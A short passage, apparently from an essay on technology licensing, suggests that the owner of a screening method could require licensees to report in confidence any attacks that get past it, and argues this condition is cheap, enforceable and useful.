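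Some license conditions hardly need a committee. For example, the owner of a screening method could ask licensees to report, in confidence, any attack that gets past it. This would burden a careless company little more than a careful one, a court could tell whether a company had complied, and every report would help the owner improve the method for everyone who uses it.
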